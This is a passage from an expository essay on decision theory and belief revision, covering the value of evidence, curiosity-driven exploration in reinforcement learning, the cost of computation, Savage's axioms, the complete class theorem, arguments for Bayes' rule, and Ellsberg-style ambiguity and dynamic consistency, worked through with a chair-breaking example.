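Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, apply the second rule to a lottery with 100 tickets. One option pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. If utility is proportional to money, the second option is worth

0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1

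so the agent prefers the sure $1,000. But if the agent learned that its ticket was one of the first eleven, the second option would be worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and it would switch. With any other ticket, both options pay $1,000. Finding out which group the ticket is in therefore has the same result as taking the second option from the start, and the agent would give up as much as $9.90 to avoid finding out. An agent that could bind itself to the sure $1,000 would have nothing to fear from the information.

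Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether cases like this show that avoiding evidence is sometimes reasonable or that this kind of caution is irrational. Calling the caution irrational is more tempting for the lottery than for the crime novel, where nobody has made a mistake.

### Curiosity in machines

An agent that values tests only by its present model won't look for errors it gives no weight to. The curiosity systems that tailcalled mentioned are one way around this. Researchers had a practical reason to build them, since a program in a large maze may never find the reward its designers placed there, and so has nothing to learn from.

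In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained a network to predict what a game-playing agent would observe after each action, and rewarded the agent more for larger prediction errors. A second network learned which actions would earn the most reward, and so sent the agent to places that the first network predicted badly. As the first network learned from what the agent found there, its error fell, and so did the reward for going back.

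This is the division of labour that tailcalled described, in which the agent chooses where to go and the first network only fits its predictions to what happened. The engineers have to keep the agent's reward from training the first network. The agent gets more reward when the predictions are bad, so the network could otherwise raise that reward by predicting worse.

Prediction error is measured against the world, so an agent rewarded for it still earns a reward when its predictor is confident but wrong. The agent also earns a reward for watching anything unpredictable. If it watches a fair coin and predicts heads with probability 0.5, its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, and learning cannot reduce it. Yuri Burda and colleagues showed this effect in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change channels at random.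 The television slowed the agent's exploration considerably.

One remedy is to reward disagreement between predictors. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta trained several predictors and used the variance of their predictions as the reward. For the coin, the predictors all settle on 0.5, so the variance goes to zero. For an unfamiliar chair, one might predict a break with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. That variance of 0.04 rewards the agent for testing chairs until the predictions agree. But if all the predictors make the same mistake about a chair, the agent has no reason to test it.

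With either reward, a curious agent will test a chair for the person with the bad hip even when no result could change that person's choice. *SENSEI* (2025), by Cansu Sancaktar and colleagues, narrows the search by combining uncertainty with a second reward, based on which scenes a model trained on images and text rates as more interesting. In simulations of a robot at a desk and of a video game, the agent discovered a variety of meaningful behaviours, whereas purely general measures of novelty often lead to little more than low-level movements. Somebody's idea of what is worth knowing therefore influences which evidence the agent gathers, while the world model still learns by predicting what the agent sees.

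### The cost of thinking

Good's theorem takes the agent's calculations for granted, but calculating also takes time. Savage pointed out in 1967 that, to comply fully with expected utility theory, a person offered a bet on a remote digit of π would have to work out the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Lipman (1991) quotes the passage at the start of *How to Decide How to Decide How to*.

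We can treat thinking as one more act to be chosen by its consequences. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea for computers. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu 1999), a summary of a chapter of their book, lists two kinds of calculation to avoid: those that take more time than the gain justifies, and those that can't change the choice. Eric Horvitz and colleagues used a similar idea, the expected value of computation, to decide how long a program should reason before acting. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman report applying this approach to high-stakes medical decisions.

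Suppose the sitter has measured the chair's legs and could use a formula to calculate the chance that the chair will break. The sitter thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer will be 0.01 and a 20% chance that it will be 0.21, which averages 0.05. Sitting down without doing the calculation is worth 4.5. Doing it first is worth 0.8 × 8.9 = 7.12, because the sitter would sit if the answer was 0.01 and stand if it was 0.21. The calculation therefore adds 2.62, so if it takes ten minutes, it is worth doing only if the sitter values each minute at less than 0.262.

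An ideal Bayesian could not be in this position, because the answer follows from measurements the sitter already has. Drawing on earlier work by Ian Hacking and Jaakko Hintikka, Lipman solves this by letting the agent give some probability to logically impossible states and treating thinking as the discovery that they are impossible. Skyrms showed that Good's theorem can then cover thinking too. The agent need not be able to say what it will learn. It only has to trust the process, meaning that its present probability, conditional on ending up with a probability of 0.21, is also 0.21.

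Estimating that ten minutes of arithmetic is worth 2.62 takes the sitter some thought, and so does deciding whether to make the estimate. Practical systems usually limit this regress by considering one calculation at a time, but that can lead to bad choices. For the person with the bad hip, a single run of the cheaper test is worth nothing. Two independent runs would catch 96% of the bad chairs and be worth 7.5, but someone who evaluates one run at a time would never do the first.

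Lipman tackled the regress by looking for a fixed point, a set of options that already contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about those options. The construction starts with the actions the agent is uncertain about and adds every way of deciding among them, including calculations that would reduce the uncertainty. The agent may be uncertain about these too, so the construction adds the ways of deciding among those, and so on.

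The set of procedures generally keeps growing after any finite number of steps, and even after the ordinary infinite sequence of steps. For example, a procedure might make one calculation about the actions, then one about ways of deciding, then one about ways of choosing among those, and so on for as long as it runs. This procedure belongs to no finite level, but an agent with all the levels available could use it. Lipman therefore continued the sequence using ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond infinity. If there is some limit on how much a single calculation can reveal, the set eventually stops growing.

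Lipman's result removes the apparent contradiction in describing a limited thinker as choosing the best way to think. Only the person building the description has to go through the sequence. At the fixed point, the thinker picks the option that seems best, and may be badly mistaken about which option is best. Lipman takes the thinker's first impressions of the options as given. The thinker can choose whether to refine them, but must base that choice on impressions it did not choose.

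### A duty to look first

A host who gives a guest a chair without checking it may have done wrong, even if the host had no interest in chairs. This seems to conflict with the orthodox view, which *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* describes, that reasons to gather evidence are only practical, because they depend on the agent's goals, interests or curiosity.

In *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* (2014), Holly Smith found a problem here for some moral theories. People often don't know the facts their duties depend on, so many philosophers base duties on what the agent believes instead. A utilitarian who does this can still explain why the host should test the chair first. Testing is the better option if the expected benefit to the guest is greater than the trouble it takes.

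The need to gather evidence is harder to explain for theories built on separate duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring people. Suppose a host has a duty not to offer a chair they believe is likely to break. A host who believes the chance of it breaking is 0.05 can offer the chair without violating this duty. Testing it first wouldn't make the host any more dutiful, and it might create a new obligation to find another chair. Smith concluded that such theories have a fatal flaw, because they can't appropriately require people to inform themselves before acting.

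A defender could add a separate duty to investigate. The host would then need to know how thoroughly to inspect the chair and when a small risk is not worth checking, which are both questions about the value of information. The defender could instead say that the host should try to make it unlikely that the guest is actually injured. This gives the host a reason to inspect the chair, but the defender then has to weigh the chances of breaching different duties against each other, much as a utilitarian weighs outcomes.

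The utilitarian explanation also has a gap when a careless host is certain that the chair is sound. The host will calculate that testing it is worth nothing, and a duty based on the host's beliefs will not require a test. We can criticise the host only by saying that the certainty was unreasonable.

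## Deriving beliefs and their revision from rational choice

Many decision theorists start from rules for choosing well and derive from them the rules that probabilities should obey, including Bayes' rule. If the derivation succeeds, the rules for revising a world model need no defence of their own, because anyone who accepts the rules for choosing has already accepted them. This differs from explaining mistaken beliefs by appeal to evidence. For example, a host who is certain that an untested chair is sound seems to have made a mistake, and the obvious explanation is that the host had no evidence for being so sure.

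### Savage's axioms

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently took the value of money for granted and defined a person's probabilities by the bets that person would accept. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities for granted and derived utilities from choices between lotteries. Savage derived both at once, from preferences between acts. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, go through the seven axioms this requires. In words, they are roughly:

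1. The agent can compare any two acts, and if it prefers sitting to leaning and leaning to standing, it prefers sitting to standing.
2. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state makes no difference to which act the agent prefers. (This is the "sure-thing principle".)
3. The agent ranks consequences in the same order in every state that matters to its choices.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
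5. The agent prefers at least one consequence to another.
6. The agent can divide the states so finely that changing an act's consequence in any single piece never reverses a strict preference.
7. If the agent likes every possible consequence of one act at least as much as it likes a second act as a whole, it likes the first act at least as much as the second.

The fourth axiom gives "more likely" a meaning that doesn't mention probability. Suppose a lottery has a hundred tickets, and the sitter doesn't care which ones they hold. They would rather win $100 if the chair breaks than hold four tickets for the same prize, but would rather hold six tickets than bet on the chair. Their probability that the chair breaks is then between 0.04 and 0.06. A lottery with more tickets would narrow the range, and the sixth axiom ensures that there are always events improbable enough to narrow it further.

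Utilities come from similar comparisons. If the sitter is indifferent between standing and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of a comfortable seat and a 1/11 chance of a fall, then the fall is ten times as far below standing as the seat is above it.

Savage proved that an agent's preferences obey the axioms if and only if they favour the act with the higher expected utility, according to some probability function and some utility function. Only one probability function can represent the preferences in this form, and the utility function is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Pawitan and Lee stress that such an agent behaves as if it had these functions and need not be aware of either. Savage wanted people to judge this notion of probability by what it contributes to the theory of decision.

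The derivation is only as convincing as its axioms, and the sure-thing principle is the most disputed. In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais offered people a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain $500,000. But between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, most prefer the latter. Removing an 89% chance of $500,000 from both options in the first choice produces the second, so these preferences violate the axiom.

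Savage first chose as most people do, then switched to the 11% chance of $500,000 and said he was correcting an error. Pawitan and Lee ask why he changed that choice rather than the other, since the axiom requires only that the two choices agree.

### When an outcome's value depends on the state

Even if someone obeys every axiom, their preferences can be divided into beliefs and values in more than one way. Suppose a person is considering bets on whether they will be in hospital next month. Two descriptions fit the same choices. In the first, they give hospital a probability of 0.2, and a dollar is worth 1 unit of utility wherever they are. In the second, they give hospital a probability of 0.5, but a dollar is worth only 0.4 units there, where there is little to buy, and 1.6 units at home.

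| Bet | Pays in hospital | Pays at home | Expected utility, first description | Expected utility, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $100 | $0 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| Home | $0 | $30 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 0.5 × 48 = 24 |
| Either | $22 | $22 | 22 | 0.5 × 8.8 + 0.5 × 35.2 = 22 |

The two descriptions agree about these bets and every other. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the general recipe. Replace the probabilities *p* with any others, *q*, that are also above zero in every state, and multiply the utilities in each state by *p*/*q*. Then

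q(s) · [p(s) / q(s)] · u = p(s) · u

so no expected utility changes. With finitely many states, an observer could use this recipe to give every agent that obeys the axioms the same even prior, however differently the agents behave.

The third axiom doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the person to rank consequences in the same order in each state, and this person prefers more money to less in both. Baccelli argues that no stricter axiom about preferences could solve the problem. We can't even tell from people's preferences which states they consider impossible. A host who is certain that the chair won't break makes the same choices as one who doesn't care what happens if it does.

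We also can't tell which description is right by watching the person learn from evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities in both descriptions by the same likelihoods, so they still agree about every bet. But they differ in accuracy. If one in five such people ends up in hospital, a forecast of 0.2 has an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. An insurer who wanted to use this person's probability would need to know which description was right, even though the person could choose their own bets well under either.

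Some philosophers reply that one description can still be the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that the derived functions need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but suggest that the agent's preferences are best explained if they are. *Realism and representations in decision theory* gives an account of when two representations say the same thing in different ways, and holds that representations can fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. These replies are reasonable, but they rely on facts about the agent's mind as well as its preferences, so they don't show that beliefs follow from rational preference alone.

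### Plans that no other plan beats

Another derivation starts from the outcomes of plans and uses the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. In *Complete Class*, the LessWrong writer abramdemski (2018) recommends it as a more consequentialist foundation than arguments in which a bookmaker exploits an agent with inconsistent probabilities. Those arguments rely on hypothetical bets that differ from the decisions the agent actually faces.

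In this example, the sitter presses on the seat before deciding whether to sit. As before, cracked chairs creak 80% of the time and sound ones 20%, and sitting is worth an average of −45 on a cracked chair and 10 on a sound one. The sitter has four plans that don't involve tossing a coin.

| Plan | Value if cracked | Value if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Always sit | −45 | 10 |
| Sit unless it creaks | −9 | 8 |
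| Sit only if it creaks | −36 | 2 |
| Always stand | 0 | 0 |

Sitting only on creaking chairs does worse in both states than sitting only on silent ones, so the sitter can reject it without assigning a probability to a crack. A plan is admissible if no other plan does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The other three plans are admissible.

The theorem is that every admissible plan maximizes expected utility under some prior, provided there are finitely many states and acts. Always sitting is best if the prior probability of a crack is below 1/19 (about 0.05). Sitting unless the chair creaks is best between 1/19 and 8/17 (about 0.47), and standing is best above 8/17.

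The proof treats each plan as a point, with its value in one state on the horizontal axis and its value in the other on the vertical axis. An agent that can toss a coin to choose between two plans can also reach the points on the line between them, so the reachable points form a convex region. No reachable point improves on an admissible plan. Some straight line through the plan's point therefore separates the reachable points from those that would be improvements, and the slope of that line gives the prior. For example, switching from "always sit" to "sit unless it creaks" gains 36 if the chair is cracked and loses 2 if it is sound. Someone indifferent between these plans must think a sound chair 18 times as likely as a cracked one, which makes the probability of a crack 1/19.

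An example from abramdemski shows why the proof needs the coin. Suppose there are two possible states. The first action is worth 1 in one state and 10 in the other, the second is worth 2 in both, and the third is worth 10 and 1. Neither the first nor the third action is better than the second in both states. But no prior makes the second action best, because the first or the third always has an expected utility of at least 5.5. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first and third has an expected utility of 5.5 in each state, so the second action isn't admissible once the agent has a coin.

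At first, abramdemski also claimed that the prior behind an admissible plan gives every state a positive probability. A commenter, jessicata, gave a counterexample. Suppose someone must state a probability *q* that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − q)² if it does and q² if it lands tails. Always answering 0 is admissible, since any other answer does worse if the coin lands tails. But that answer is best only for someone who is certain of tails. The post's author accepted the correction, because the separating line may run parallel to an axis, which gives one state no weight. (With finitely many actions, as in the chair example, one can always find a line that gives every state some weight.)

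Conversely, a plan that is best under a prior is guaranteed to be admissible only if the prior gives every state a positive probability. A host who is certain that the chair is sound may be indifferent between putting it on a thick carpet and putting it at the top of the stairs. The carpet is better if the chair is cracked, but the host gives that state zero probability, so it doesn't affect the choice.

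A derivation of probability shouldn't begin with probabilities, yet this one uses the 80% and 20% chances of a creak. To avoid this, abramdemski makes the states more detailed, so that each specifies whether the chair creaks as well as whether it breaks. The theorem still applies, but it rules out much less. Sitting only on creaking chairs is now admissible, because no other plan does as well both when a creaking chair would hold and when a silent one would break. It is the best plan for someone who believes that creaking chairs are the safe ones. So the earlier version excluded this plan by using part of the sitter's world model, the information that cracked chairs creak more often.

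The result also depends on the standard a plan must meet. In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) compare four kinds of admissibility, including one for predictions that must contain the truth as often as promised. They prove that none of the four sets of admissible procedures contains another. Each kind has its own type of proof of optimality, and a prior provides that proof for only one of them. For the usual kind of admissibility, *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) extends Wald's approach beyond finite problems by using priors that can include infinitely small probabilities.

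### Fitting a prior to a plan

Another of jessicata's objections is harder to answer. If two people reach a bargain that wastes nothing, an observer can describe it as maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. But the observer derives the weights from the bargain, and the two people didn't use them to reach it. According to jessicata, the same criticism applies to Bayesian decision theory, since the theorem rationalises a plan without showing how the agent arrived at it. The post's author mostly agreed.

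Suppose a sitter has no opinion about whether the chair is cracked and wants to minimize their maximum expected regret. The best plan is worth 0 if the chair is cracked and 10 if it is sound. The sitter can keep expected regret to about 5.3 in either state by choosing at random between two plans. With probability 10/17 they sit unless the chair creaks, and with probability 7/17 they stand whether or not it creaks. This mixture has the highest expected utility for someone who gives a crack a probability of 8/17, but the sitter never gave it a probability.

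In *Bayes Contingent Plans*, Green and Park (1993) found a consistency condition that a plan must meet for an observer to describe it as maximising conditional expected utility. They showed that Savage's version of minimax theory, which guards against the worst case, leads to plans that meet this condition. So an agent can meet it without a prior, much as a robot that looks up its answers in a book can act as if it were predicting collapses.

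### Brown's argument for Bayes' rule

Neither derivation yet shows that an agent should revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Under Savage's axioms, the sitter would, before pressing on the seat, treat the probability of a crack as 4/13, or about 0.31, when choosing among bets that count only if the chair creaks. But the axioms don't determine what the sitter should believe after hearing the creak.

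Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, argued for Bayes' rule by comparing plans. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives the proof line by line. Let *s* be a state, *e* a possible piece of evidence and aₑ the act that the plan prescribes after *e*. By the agent's present probabilities, the expected utility of the plan is

Σₑ Σₛ P(s and e) · U(aₑ, s)

Each act appears only in the terms for its own piece of evidence. The agent can therefore find the best plan by taking each *e* separately and choosing the act with the highest

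Σₛ P(s and e) · U(a, s)

Dividing by P(e) doesn't change which act comes first, because it divides the score of every act by the same positive number. Since P(s and e)/P(e) is P(s | e), the score becomes

Σₛ P(s | e) · U(a, s)

which is the expected utility of the act after an update by Bayes' rule. The best plan is therefore to do whatever an agent would do if it updated by Bayes' rule and then maximised expected utility. Any other way of updating also leads to some act after each piece of evidence, so it amounts to some other plan, and that plan can't be better by the agent's present probabilities.

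The arithmetic is the same as in Good's theorem, but Brown compared ways of updating instead of comparing looking with not looking.

With a prior of 0.1 for a crack, sitting after a creak contributes 0.08 × (−45) + 0.18 × 10 = −1.8 to a plan's expected utility, and sitting after silence contributes 0.02 × (−45) + 0.72 × 10 = 6.3. The best plan is to stand after a creak and sit after silence, which has an expected utility of 6.3, compared with 4.5 for ignoring the creak and always sitting.

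Someone who raises the probability of a crack only to 0.25 after a creak will also stand and get 6.3, so this decision gives no reason to prefer Bayes' rule. But if a fall were worth −60, sitting would be better only when the chance of a break was below 1/7 (about 0.143). The person who moved to 0.25 would put that chance at 0.125 and sit. Bayes' rule puts it at 0.154, which favors standing, and the plan of standing after a creak is better by the person's own earlier probabilities. As *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains, Bayes' rule never has a lower expected utility than another rule, and for some sets of options it has a higher one.

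The argument needs several assumptions, most of which *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) sets out:

- The agent will become certain of exactly one of a known set of possible pieces of evidence, as when reading digital bathroom scales.
- It has a prior probability for each of them.
- Its updating rule allows only one response to each.
- It will maximise expected utility afterwards.
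- The plan or updating rule affects the outcome only through the acts it leads to, which is not true if, say, somebody has predicted the plan and acted on the prediction.

The proof also concerns a plan the agent makes before the evidence comes in. Suppose the sitter planned to move to a probability of 0.31 after a creak but actually moves to 0.15, and so sits. Sitting is the better act by the new probabilities. Showing that the sitter has gone wrong requires a further premise, such as that a rational agent plans how to respond to evidence and keeps to its plans.

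An agent could also follow the best plan without updating its beliefs. The sitter could write "stand if it creaks" on a card, obey the card, and keep believing that the probability of a crack is 0.1. Brown's argument shows what an agent should do after a creak. To conclude that the agent's beliefs should change too, we have to assume that it will use them to choose.

### Bets before and after the evidence

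David Lewis gave another argument for Bayes' rule from its effects on choice. Suppose the sitter plans to raise the probability of a crack to 0.5 after a creak. Before the test, a bookmaker pays the sitter $40 for a promise of $130 if the chair is cracked, with the deal cancelled if the chair doesn't creak. The price is fair because the sitter's current probability of a crack given a creak is 4/13. If the chair creaks, the sitter will consider $65 a fair price for buying back the promise, and will lose $25 by doing so. The bookmaker also offers a side bet on which the sitter wins $18.50 if the chair creaks and loses $6.50 if it doesn't. This is fair too, because the chance of a creak is 0.26. If the chair creaks, the side bet reduces the $25 loss to $6.50, so the sitter loses $6.50 whether or not it creaks.

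The argument has a gap if the sitter's response isn't fixed in advance. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* shows that some rules allowing more than one response are safe from this kind of exploitation, even if Bayes' rule gives none of those responses. For example, a sitter who might move to 0.2 or 0.4 after a creak is safe, provided they would have followed Bayes' rule after silence. Brown's comparison still counts against this sitter if the response is random, because tossing a coin between plans can't have higher expected utility than the best one.

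### Accuracy

Cracked chairs creak four times as often as sound ones, which is a reason to raise the probability of a crack from 0.1 to 0.31 after hearing a creak. That reason would be just as good for somebody who was never going to sit down. It seems odd to justify the change by what the sitter might do or lose when this simpler reason is available.

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) argued for Bayes' rule without relying on practical decisions. They gave each set of probabilities an epistemic utility, which depends only on those probabilities and the true state of the world. They proved that, under certain conditions, Bayes' rule is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility.

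Their proof is almost the same as Brown's, as Pettigrew points out, with the choice of an act replaced by the choice of a set of probabilities. It needs one more condition, that an agent expects its own probabilities to have a higher epistemic utility than any others. Measuring inaccuracy by squared error satisfies this condition. If the agent's probability is *p*, the expected squared error of some other probability *q* is

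p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Measuring by the plain difference between the probability and the truth doesn't satisfy the condition. An agent with a probability of 0.31 for a crack would then expect to be most accurate by moving to 0. A common argument for the condition is that any set of probabilities could be the uniquely rational one to have, for instance if the agent learned that they were the objective chances. A measure of accuracy shouldn't then advise the agent to abandon them.

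Someone who plans to update by Bayes' rule after pressing on the seat expects a squared error of about 0.075, compared with 0.09 for someone who plans to ignore the result. Moving only to a probability of 0.25 after a creak adds about 0.0009 to the expected error, even though it doesn't change the ordinary sitter's choice.

This argument still uses a principle of decision theory, because it requires the agent to maximise an expected value. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's *Consequences of Minimizing Inaccuracy* derives the main Bayesian rules from the norm "Approximate the truth". Someone who wants to defend the rules of belief without appealing to the rules of choice may find even this too close to choosing. But the argument doesn't depend on what the carpenter wants from the chair, so a carpenter and a sitter with the same prior will arrive at the same number even if their aims differ. That seems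 to be most of what a defender of separation of justification needs.

### Putting decision theory first

A participant in an online forum discussion claimed that decision theory has to come before epistemology, or at least be developed alongside it. The participant argued that in a world where you can do magic if and only if you believe you can, you should believe it, and that you can reach this conclusion only if decision theory comes first.

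Brown's derivation doesn't support this argument, because it assumes that beliefs affect outcomes only through the acts they lead to. In the magic example, the belief itself changes what is possible. Accuracy doesn't settle whether to believe in magic either, since believing and not believing would both turn out to be correct.

The participant also suggested, more modestly, that researchers are confused about both decision theory and world models for agents that are part of the world they model, and might make more progress by working on the two together than by completing a theory of knowledge before adding a theory of choice. This strategy is sensible, but it doesn't require either theory to be more fundamental.

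Decision theory can't supply an agent's beliefs from nothing. Brown's formula contains P from the start. The preferences in Savage's theory already reflect what the agent thinks about the world, since a sitter who prefers to bet that the chair will break will usually explain this by pointing to something about the chair. All three derivations also start from a list of states that somebody else has drawn up.

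### Which prior?

None of the derivations determines which prior the agent should have. Pawitan and Lee note that Savage, in his account of Bayesian updating, doesn't discuss how to get one. The complete class theorem guarantees only that some prior fits, and abramdemski accepts that realistic agents have further reasons to spread their probabilities widely. Leitgeb and Pettigrew do derive the characteristic claim of objective Bayesianism from their norm of accuracy, but only by adding an assumption they call rather strong.

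De Finetti's answer was that people who start with different opinions will eventually agree as evidence accumulates. Suppose two hosts assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 to a crack in the chair, and each press on the seat is an independent test. After five creaks, their probabilities are about 0.991 and 0.999. A host who started at zero stays at zero, and can offer a guest the chair without violating Savage's axioms or Bayes' rule, or following an inadmissible plan.

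## Cases in which revision must depend on the plan

If the hosts who start at 0.1 and 0.5 each update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act, they will follow the plan they would have picked in advance. Brown's proof of this assumes that the agent assigns one probability to each state, and that a plan affects the outcome only through the acts it leads to. If either assumption fails, an agent that updates first and chooses afterwards may do something it would earlier have paid to prevent.

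### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described bets on urns whose contents people only partly know. In one version, the urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
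| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that judges bets by their worst case prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". People typically have the same preferences. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in a survey that these choices conflict with the idea that a person's uncertain beliefs are probabilities. The first preference suggests that black is less likely than red, but the second suggests that black is more likely. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same on both bets in each pair and so shouldn't affect the choice between them.

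Now suppose the agent will win $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent will be told so and then bet on red or black. Planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which is worth $66.67. Planning to bet on red is worth only $33.33 in the worst case, so the agent plans to bet on black.

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow, and updates every probability in its range by Bayes' rule. If the chance of black was *b*, the chance of red is now

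(1/3) / (1/3 + b)

The probability of red is 1 if the urn had no black balls and 1/3 if it had 60. A bet on red is now worth at least $33.33, while a bet on black may be worth nothing, so the agent switches to red.

The agent foresaw this news and planned for it. The plan was safe because the fewer black balls there are, the more yellow ones there must be. Once yellow is ruled out, a bet on black loses that protection.

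Switching can cost the agent money whatever the colour of the ball. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket for "red or yellow" and pays $10 to exchange it for "black or yellow". If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the agent pays another $10 to exchange black for red, and has spent $20 to get back to its original bet. If the ball is yellow, the agent has spent $10 on an exchange that made no difference.

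### What might have happened

Dynamic consistency requires that an agent still be willing to carry out its best plan when the time comes. Consequentialism, as economists use the word, requires that a choice depend only on what can still happen, how likely it is and what it would be worth, so prizes the agent can no longer win must not affect the choice.

This property is narrower than choosing by consequences. An agent chooses by consequences if it compares whole plans by their expected outcomes, picks the best and keeps to it, even if that plan was best partly because of the yellow prize.

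Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad* that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule has both properties. If an agent with Ellsberg's preferences judges a plan only by its outcome in each state, it must sometimes give up one of these properties.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued against consequentialism in the economists' sense. On his view, a risk someone has already borne can still affect what they want next, just as a meal they have already eaten can. An agent whose preferences violate the sure-thing principle therefore has no reason to choose as if the rest of the decision problem had never existed.

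### Updating to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, give updating rules for an agent that holds a range of probabilities. The rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of those probabilities, selected so that the plan that was best before the update is still best after it.

If yellow pays $100, the agent planned to bet on black, so it keeps only the probabilities that make black at least as likely as red, those with *b* at least 1/3. After updating, the chance of black is between 1/2 and 2/3, and the agent still bets on black. If yellow pays nothing, the agent planned to bet on red, so it keeps only the probabilities with *b* at most 1/3. The chance of red is then between 1/2 and 1. In both cases the agent starts with the same opinions and receives the same evidence, but it ends up with different beliefs because of a prize it can no longer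 win.

The agent can't avoid this by giving red and black a probability of 1/2 each in both cases, as Hanany and Klibanoff show by adding a third option. This option pays $55 whether the ball is red or black, and yellow pays the same as before. Adding it doesn't change either plan. But at a probability of 1/2, a bet on either color is worth only $50, so the agent would abandon its plan and take the $55. To keep to its plan, it must give red a probability of at least 0.55 if yellow pays nothing and at most 0.45 if yellow pays $100.

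Hanany and Klibanoff prove that any rule of this kind must depend on which options are available, though it need not depend on which plan the agent picked if several were equally good. For agents that maximise expected utility, by contrast, Bayes' rule is the only rule that preserves the agent's plan without depending on the other options.

Their version of dynamic consistency is deliberately weak. It compares the planned act only with available alternatives that would have had the same result if the ball had been yellow. They show that no rule could preserve the agent's whole ranking of those alternatives. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) later gave algorithms that make the approach practical.

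This is hard to accept as an account of what to believe. The agent's estimate of how likely the ball is to be black shouldn't depend on what a yellow ball would have paid.

### Keeping a record of the other branch

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. It keeps the agent to its plan without discarding any probabilities. The agent works with sets of probability distributions and picks the plan with the best worst case. Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains what such an agent must remember when it receives evidence.

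Suppose one hypothesis assigned the evidence a probability of 50% and another assigned it 1%. An agent that updates each hypothesis separately and then considers the worst case between them ignores the fact that the evidence favours the first by fifty to one. To avoid this, the agent can leave each hypothesis's probabilities as they are, without rescaling them to add up to 1, and attach to each hypothesis the expected utility it gives to the branches that did not happen.

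In the urn example with a $100 prize for yellow, that number is 100 × (2/3 − b), because 2/3 − b was the chance of yellow. Betting on black is then worth

100b + 100 × (2/3 − b) = 66.67

whatever *b* is. Betting on red is worth 33.33 + 100 × (2/3 − b), which falls to 33.33 if there are no yellow balls. The agent therefore stays with black. If yellow pays nothing, the extra number is zero, and the agent bets on red as planned.

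Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which the evidence, a fair coin flip, is equally likely on both hypotheses. An agent sees the coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". On the first hypothesis, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. On the second, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" is worth at least 0.5 on average on either hypothesis, while naming the side that came up is worth only 0.25 on the second. But if the agent sees heads and ignores the tails branch, either answer could earn 1 or 0, so it has no reason to prefer "tails". Adding what it expected from the tails branch, weighted by the chance of tails (0.5 on the first hypothesis and 0.25 on the second), restores the original comparison.

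The extra number depends on the agent's utilities and on what it would have done in the other branch. A carpenter could give the agent the original range of probabilities, but could not finish updating it in this way without knowing what the agent wants and what it had planned. The probabilities still depend only on the evidence, but the further information the agent needs in order to choose depends on the plan. The example therefore counts more against computational separation than against the idea that beliefs should depend only on evidence.

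### One probability, or a change of mind

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, by contrast, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) reject the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational, because accepting it leads to behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as caring about irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information.

An agent with a single probability for each colour avoids this problem. If it gives black a probability of 0.4, for example, it prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", because the first has a 0.67 chance of winning and the second 0.60. After learning that the ball is not yellow, it gives black about 0.55 and still prefers the first bet. But the description of the urn gives no reason to choose 0.4 over 0.3. An agent that settles on 1/3 because neither black nor yellow seems favoured must value bets on black and red equally, even though it knows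 how many red balls there are and not how many black ones.

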